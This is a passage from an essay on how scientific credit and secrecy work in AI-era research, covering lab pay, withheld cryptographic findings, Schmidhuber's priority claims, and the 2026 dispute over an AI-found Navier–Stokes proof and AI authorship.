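Visa applications document some of what laboratories pay. In filings that Business Insider examined in 2025, Anthropic listed base salaries between $300,000 and $690,000 for 14 technical employees, and OpenAI listed salaries of up to $530,000. These figures leave out shares and bonuses, which can be worth more than the salary. Reports of much larger packages are harder to check. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta, a competitor, had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A senior Meta executive replied that only a few leadership posts came with sums of that kind.

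*Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that such pay rests on a legend about lone geniuses. It cites a study of papers published from 1900 to 2011 to support its view that science is a team sport. But the success of teams does not show that all their members are equally easy to replace. If a company spends $1 billion on training and one employee can make that training 2% more efficient than the next-best candidate could, she is worth $20 million more to the company, even if her ideas are only slightly better. Managers may not be able to tell who was responsible for the 2%, however, because the gains from separate changes often overlap.

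Little public evidence shows how laboratories make that judgment. Anthropic has told applicants that researchers and engineers share one title, "member of technical staff", and that engineers are often first authors on its papers. It says in its job advertisements that it values impact over work on "smaller and more specific puzzles". Under such a policy, Mei's work could count for a lot because it improved the company's main model, while a neat result that no product needed would count for little. Google also rates its employees by impact, under a review system it introduced in 2022. These are the companies' own accounts of what they reward, and they do not show who gets promoted.

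Researchers need computing time to test their ideas. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control very capable AI. When Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Google has also had trouble dividing its computing power. In August 2026 it tightened its control over DeepMind, and Seol (2026) reported in the Korean outlet iNews24 that people inside the company hoped this would ease competition between projects for processors. According to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), the reorganisation also raised fresh concerns about the laboratory's autonomy.

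Researchers who dislike these arrangements can leave. In a 2025 report on jobs in technology, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic was growing fast, and a firm that hires heavily draws more people from everywhere, so these ratios don't show why the engineers moved.

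Press reports can suggest researchers' motives but can't establish how common they are. In June 2026 a journalist at Fortune (2026) guessed that one researcher had left DeepMind for Anthropic mainly for better scientific opportunities, not for money. Two months later, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind was struggling to keep its top researchers and facing an employee revolt over its work for the military. The guess about the researcher is only an anecdote, but a secretive firm can still offer interesting problems and able colleagues.

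Employees who change firms take knowledge with them. They are not allowed to copy their old employer's code, but they can hardly forget which ideas failed there. Firms have tried to slow this spread. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind had held some of its British staff to agreements not to join a competitor for up to a year after leaving, while continuing to pay them. California, where many of the American laboratories are based, does not enforce such agreements. Hiring spreads some findings without publication, but only to firms that can afford to hire, and the people who made the discoveries get no public credit.

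### Weaknesses that two companies kept secret

Some people think laboratories should publish less. The post *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* on the Effective Altruism Forum praised DeepMind for apparently avoiding publicity and holding back some of its research. Its author expected an AI arms race to kill everyone and thought that published advances would speed it up. On that view, scientists' duty to share their results does not apply to a whole field. Research on breaking encryption raises a narrower version of the problem, because publishing a method could immediately help criminals but could also help defenders replace vulnerable systems.

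In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's researchers had used an AI model to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result threatened any system in use, and outsiders could check both. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone could run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and see within hours whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to check because the attack gave only a modest speed-up, which can't be demonstrated by breaking the cipher. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to make sure that it proves the right theorem.

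VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began privately telling the American government about their unexpectedly fast progress, and that the secret held for months. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had informed the government first and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

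Without dates, nobody outside can tell who was first. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, may know when each company reported its findings, much as academies once held sealed notes for scientists. The companies could settle the matter later if they published a digital fingerprint of each paper now, which, like Hooke's anagram, would fix the contents without revealing them. They have not announced any plan to do this, and any credit goes to the firms until they name the researchers.

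Cryptographers have lost credit through secrecy before. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the same encryption method that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977, now known as RSA after their initials. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997, and in 2002 Rivest, Shamir and Adleman won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for theirs. Cocks lost most of the recognition because his work was secret, even though the public learned of the method only four years after he devised it.

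The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser accepts some secrecy about findings. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that researchers should disclose threats to existing systems carefully, because defenders may need time to respond. But she opposes slowing down research, because people can trust encryption only if it has survived serious attempts to break it, and no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and it is supported by two companies' separate discoveries of weaknesses.

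Secrecy can help defenders only until attackers find the same weakness independently. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of finding it each year. Publishing the companies' methods would give them to attackers immediately. If the companies keep quiet, defenders have about a 71% chance of getting at least six months before attackers catch up, but only a 12.5% chance of getting at least three years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to newer encryption by mid-2027, which is a sensible use of that time.

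A pause in research is harder to justify on these grounds, since defenders can't prepare for a weakness that nobody on their side has found. The best argument for a pause is that rivals might steal the findings. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. A laboratory that looks for weaknesses may do more harm than good if rivals are more likely to steal a finding than to make it themselves, but if they are close to making it anyway, a pause mainly deprives defenders of a warning. No public evidence shows which is closer to the truth.

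Accounts of the pause differ. VandeHei writes that the government asked the companies to stop this work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources who say all three stopped, with Anthropic inactive since October and Google since November. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument against slowing research and did not mention a pause.

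Reuters' sources also say that the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to demand the first look at important findings. Altman has said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Under such rules, only officials and researchers with clearance would share a discovery. Other scientists could not check the work or build on it, so the arrangement would not satisfy Merton's norms of communism and organized skepticism.

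This secrecy is still easier to justify than the secrecy around GPT-4. The companies gave the findings to people who could act on them, and they accepted some burdens, such as changing their own encryption sooner and restricting what customers can do with their models. A firm that was merely protecting a lead would have had little reason to tell the government. But if the companies are only postponing their duty to share, they should set an end date, and they gave none. When Google's Project Zero team finds a flaw in software, it normally gives the maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, so the companies would need a much longer period. A fixed date for review would at least give the researchers some prospect of publishing under their own names.

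## Disputes over credit in machine learning and for results found by AI

Researchers who publish under their own names can still lose credit if later researchers don't cite them. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who published the LSTM with Sepp Hochreiter in 1997, has complained for years that this has happened to him and to others.

### Schmidhuber and the 2024 Nobel Prize

In October 2024 John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. Hopfield's best-known network, from 1982, stores patterns and can recover a whole one from a fragment. That December, in a report called "A Nobel Prize for Plagiarism", Schmidhuber accused both laureates of failing to cite their predecessors. He pointed out that the Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari had described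 such a network in 1972, and that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had trained networks with several layers in Soviet Ukraine in 1965.

Hinton had answered a similar charge in 2020 about backpropagation, the standard method of working out how to adjust a network's connections. He said he had never claimed to have invented it, and that he and his co-authors had not known its history when they published their famous 1986 paper. He did claim to have shown clearly that networks trained this way could learn useful internal representations.

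Hinton's reply is a good answer to the charge that he took credit for the invention, but authors who learn of a predecessor late still owe a correction. Schmidhuber also assigns credit by date, while Hinton assigns it by what led other researchers to adopt the method. Schmidhuber traces parts of the field back to Leibniz and Gauss, but a prize committee could not sensibly include them. Amari has a much stronger claim, because he worked on the same kind of network as Hopfield and for the same purpose. The Nobel limit of three laureates doesn't explain his omission, since the committee chose only two.

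### The steps before the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 mathematicians made a similar complaint about a proof found by AI. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them wins the prize. A and B state that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. C and D state that a flow can blow up, and they allow a smooth outside force.

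Most people looking for a blowup relied on computer simulations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed an approach that didn't use computers in his 2021 doctoral dissertation. By 2023 he and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, had used it to make a version of the Euler equations blow up. These equations describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction.

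Their method builds a flow in layers, each with finer ripples than the last. Tao explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that each new layer should make the flow much more violent while requiring only a tiny extra force. The difficulty is keeping the total force smooth, as the prize requires. Suppose the force for layer *k* has size 10⁻ᵏ but its ripples are 100ᵏ times as fine as those of the original force. The total force is small, but the slope of layer *k*'s force is about 10⁻ᵏ × 100ᵏ = 10ᵏ, which grows without limit, so the total force is jagged.

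Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, set out to remove this defect. Buckmaster describes their work as a personal collaboration that used AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. He says progress was slow for most of a year, until 15 August 2026, when they obtained a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and a related system. A week later they had checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that verifies every step of an argument.

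They did not publish at once because the first AI-written proof was, in Buckmaster's words, "the most horrendous I have ever read", and they wanted to make it something people could follow. They had not solved the prize problem, but Tao thought their method was likely to extend to it, and Quanta Magazine reports that they had an unverified proof for an easier version.

### From a rumor to an announcement

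OpenAI gives its side in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They had been training a much stronger model since 28 August and decided to try it on all the open problems. They gave the different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of AI agents, which could run programs and read a stored copy of the internet.

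Nearly 100 agents first settled the Euler question for a fluid with no outside force, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. On 5 September, 88 hours after the effort began, a group of about 10,000 agents found a blowup with a smooth force, which proves versions C and D. Another model needed 17 more hours to check the proof in Lean. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

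Buckmaster and Alpöge had meanwhile heard that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. On 3 September, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician there to say that they would soon post their work, and asked to talk the following week. He says he was asked in reply for details "to avoid competing". The same day, Tao (2026) warned on social media that a mostly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

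Bubeck and a colleague spoke to Buckmaster on 6 September, and the talks ended badly. Buckmaster responded at 11:58 p.m. the next day, according to Scientific American, by posting the Euler paper, two others and his account of events. About twelve hours later OpenAI announced its proof. The company acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been first to solve the forced Euler problem, and said it would not claim the million dollars.

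### What each side offered and refused

Buckmaster says OpenAI made two proposals. Under the first, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes proof a day later. Under the second, Buckmaster would also write a paper by himself presenting the Navier–Stokes proof and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. He says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. He also says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

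TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's statement that he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from authorship of his own work. He says they had been discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, with Buckmaster as lead author, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career and said he had withdrawn it immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his staff had acted with integrity and had offered to let the pair announce first and to suggest that the pair receive the prize.

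Nobody independent has checked these accounts of private conversations. Their claims about authorship could both be true, since Buckmaster's second proposal concerned the Navier–Stokes paper, while Bubeck's denial covers the work that Alpöge had done himself. The accounts still conflict on whether the career remark was a threat.

Even on Bubeck's account, the offer was a poor way to share credit. He had texted Alpöge, "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan." But neither Alpöge nor Tristan Buckmaster had proved the Navier–Stokes result, and Buckmaster had not seen the proof. Buckmaster could have earned authorship of a new exposition by writing it, but with all the accolades he would have been rewarded, much like a guest author, for a discovery he had not made. If the honor was meant partly for the earlier work the two had done together, leaving out Alpöge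 because of his employer would also have conflicted with universalism.

OpenAI had a reasonable interest in keeping its unreleased model away from a competitor's employee. It could protect that interest without choosing between the collaborators, and in the end it did, by publishing its own proof and crediting both men for theirs.

OpenAI's announcement was less careful about the earlier steps. It named neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa, although Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted efforts relied heavily on their work. A mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) asked whether nobody at OpenAI had thought to ask the system for a literature review. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

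### What a rumor is worth

Altman confirmed that a rumor had prompted the effort. The rumor was wrong about Navier–Stokes, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved only related problems. Even so, the rumor could be useful because it made success seem likely enough to justify the expense.

If an attempt costs $5 million and success would be worth $50 million to the company in reputation, the attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above 10%. A rumor that raises the company's estimate of that chance from 2% to 20% would therefore justify the attempt, even if it contains no hint about how to solve the problem. In that case, the people behind the rumored work have made the discovery happen sooner, but they haven't contributed to the argument. OpenAI had a powerful new model and might well have tried the problem soon anyway.

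A hint about the method would have been a much larger contribution. Buckmaster says almost nobody else was trying to reach the prize through a smooth force, so he became suspicious when he heard the word "forced". He also says OpenAI eventually agreed that it sent its first prompt after receiving information about the pair's work. OpenAI replies that it tried all four versions. Records of how many agents it assigned to each version, and when, would help show whether it had any reason to favor C and D before its own agents made progress.

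### Sharing when a rival can arrive overnight

Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* quotes Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, warning that even a rumor can now set off a massive AI effort to finish a problem before the original researchers have developed their ideas. Mathematicians may therefore stop sharing promising directions.

For two equally able researchers, Boyer's model recommends hiding a first step only if the second earns more than about twice as much credit. A rival with thousands of agents changes that calculation. Suppose the first step is worth 1 unit of credit and the last is worth *v*. If a mathematician publishes the first, she gets its credit for certain, but a company notices and leaves her only a 10% chance of completing the last. If she says nothing, she has an 80% chance of finishing both before anyone else and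 a 20% chance of losing both. She should hide the first step if

0.8(1 + *v*) > 1 + 0.1*v*,

which is true when *v* is above about 0.29. Secrecy then pays even if the final step earns less than a third as much as the first.

In the models of Heesen and of Banerjee and colleagues, sharing is safer when there are more rivals, because they are already working on the problem and would soon catch up with anyone who hid a result. But OpenAI joined this race only after hearing about it. If publication attracts the strongest rival, having more potential competitors can make people more secretive.

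A million-dollar prize for the last step makes this worse. The money can't have been OpenAI's main reason, since the company declined to claim it, but fame is harder to decline. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa published their method before the hardest part was done, as Hamilton had with the Poincaré conjecture, and others completed the work. Letting them share the prize, as the Clay rules would allow, would show researchers that an early step can be worth publishing even if somebody with far more computing power takes the last one.

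### What could show independence

Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, throughout the project. Their work might therefore have reached OpenAI's system if employees read the drafts, agents found them while working, or the model learned from them in training.

OpenAI denied the first two. Its researcher Noam Brown said nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the agents had no access to the live web, though he acknowledged that the company's monitors used to run only on released products, not during evaluations. On training, OpenAI said in its announcement that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, although it thought this unlikely. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports a stronger denial by OpenAI that Buckmaster's Codex prompts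 could have influenced the system in any way.

Buckmaster wrote in September that he was not accusing anyone of anything. He later said, according to 华尔街见闻, that there was no evidence OpenAI had used his data, but that the method and timing strongly suggested it.

A similar method is weak evidence that the drafts influenced the model. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, a collection of posts and reports, notes that Scientific American reported Bubeck's concession that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar route. But anyone could read the Spaniards' papers, so the similarity could have arisen without the drafts. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% chance that the drafts influenced the model, and expects a similar method in 90% of cases with influence and 60% without it. Seeing a similar method raises the 10% only to about 14%. If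 instead both proofs contained the same odd mistake, which would occur in 30% of cases with influence and 1% without it, the estimate would rise to about 77%.

Better evidence would come from OpenAI's records. TNW lists three questions: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and whether the company will release the agents' logs. The plan matters because OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out (Mills, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). An outside examiner could check the 2.7 million messages the agents sent while solving the problem to see whether they developed the layered method from published papers or adopted it without explanation.

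Logs cannot show everything a model learned in training. If a model that OpenAI had finished training before August succeeded at the same task, that would prove the August drafts were unnecessary. If it failed, it might just be a weaker model. Checking the proof in Lean would not show whether the drafts were needed. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz as saying that such checking "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit".

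Torres describes a second allegation. The mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun reportedly believe that OpenAI's model Astra absorbed their unpublished ChatGPT discussions and used them in a proof about infinite groups. Two unproven suspicions don't establish the pattern Torres sees, but they are a reason for companies to keep records that could clear them. A laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of its training data and prompts before it starts on a famous problem, and researchers could do the same with their drafts. An outsider would still have to inspect the fingerprinted material to judge whether a result was independent.

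### The Fields Medalists' letter

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Terence Tao, published an open letter, which Tao (2026) posted in full as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The letter, which names no company, says that firms use famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians value them for the understanding people gain by working on them. It also says that companies often announce solutions in a rush, without time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, and that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions".

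A week later the letter had over 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicts that the objections will not age well, because what counts as mathematical understanding has changed many times. He accepts that interpreting an AI's proof may take many mathematicians but does not see that as a defect.

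Timothy Gowers, who started the Polymath project, also declined to sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he says he agrees with much of the letter but doesn't think understanding is the right main goal for every mathematician, since some mainly want to solve problems. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to models but has never paid him.

Gowers's objection does not answer the complaint about citation, because a person who cares only about solutions should still want to know whose method produced one. The letter also points to work that few people reward. It says that ideas conceived by AI would never become fully alive without mathematicians willing to develop them. According to 华尔街见闻, mathematicians at the California Institute of Technology complained in another letter that people who check and repair AI results receive no pay, authorship or acknowledgement.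 If machines make proofs easy to produce, explaining them becomes the slow step, and a community that rewards difficulty should give more credit for explanation.

### The proofs of 20 November

Buckmaster and Alpöge kept working, and on 20 November they released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a proof for the Euler equations. They used AI heavily for both proofs and checked both in Lean. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao describes the Euler proof as readable, while the Navier–Stokes paper still needed a professional write-up.

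The new Navier–Stokes result is stronger than OpenAI's. A force of zero is a smooth force, so a blowup without any force also answers the forced question, but a blowup with a force does not answer the unforced one. If the two proofs had appeared in the opposite order, OpenAI's theorem would have added little except a different method. Under the priority rule, OpenAI still gets the credit for settling the prize problem, and Buckmaster and Alpöge get the credit for showing that blowup can occur without a force.

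The Euler case is more awkward because OpenAI had said in September that its agents had solved the unforced version. The human-readable proof is valuable either way because it lets mathematicians learn from the solution, which the medalists had said was the point of solving such problems.

### Who signs when AI does the work

In the same post, Tao reported that Alpöge had used an internal AI model to generate an enormous proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof existed only as Lean code. Tao was glad that there was at least "a human author to communicate with", evidently meaning someone who could help people understand the proof.

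A company could also post a paper that lists the model as the only author, for example after the model finds a short proof that settles a famous problem and the company's researchers confirm it.

Most journals would not accept an AI as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, said in 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. *Nature* and *Science* adopted similar rules that year. So did arXiv, where mathematicians and physicists post papers before peer review. It tells people not to list AI language tools as authors, to report significant use of them, and to take full responsibility for everything in the paper. Before these rules, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger had for decades listed his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad.

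The rules make sense for assigning responsibility, but they can make bylines misleading. If a mathematician gives a model a famous problem, receives a complete proof and signs it alone, readers will think she found it. Naming the model as the author avoids that mistake, but it hides the people who trained the model, chose the problem and checked the answer, and it gives the recognition to a company's product. A model doesn't need a job or a grant, so credit can't do for it what Merton thought credit did for scientists.

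A better paper would state plainly that the model found the argument, and name the people who contributed and someone who will take responsibility for the result. Hiring committees could then reward people for their own contributions.

Researchers have proposed ways to record how much of the work AI did. Agents4Science, an experimental conference held in October 2025, required AI systems to be the main authors. Its organizers asked people to say whether the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing were each almost all human, mostly human, mostly AI or almost all AI. In 2026 Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading mathematical results by how independently the AI had worked, and attaching "human-AI interaction cards" that record the important exchanges.

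Percentages and grades have the same weakness as CRediT statements, since the people who fill them in have an interest in the answer. A single suggestion can also matter more than hours of prompting. Bubeck told Alpöge that the Navier–Stokes proof had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says he learned during the call that a whole team had been working on it, and OpenAI's announcement describes people moving agents, choosing easier problems and passing on ideas. Both descriptions could be fair, since human input can be measured by the words people wrote or by the decisions they made.

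With AI, however, people can sometimes measure what a human decision added by running the system again without it. If a model proves a theorem in two of ten attempts on its own, and in seven of ten when a mathematician suggests a lemma, her suggestion raised the chance of success by about 50 percentage points. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, and each repeat of an effort like OpenAI's would cost millions of dollars, though the test may soon be cheap for smaller problems. The test also works only if the model has not learned from the first proof, so laboratories would have to keep the version that found it.
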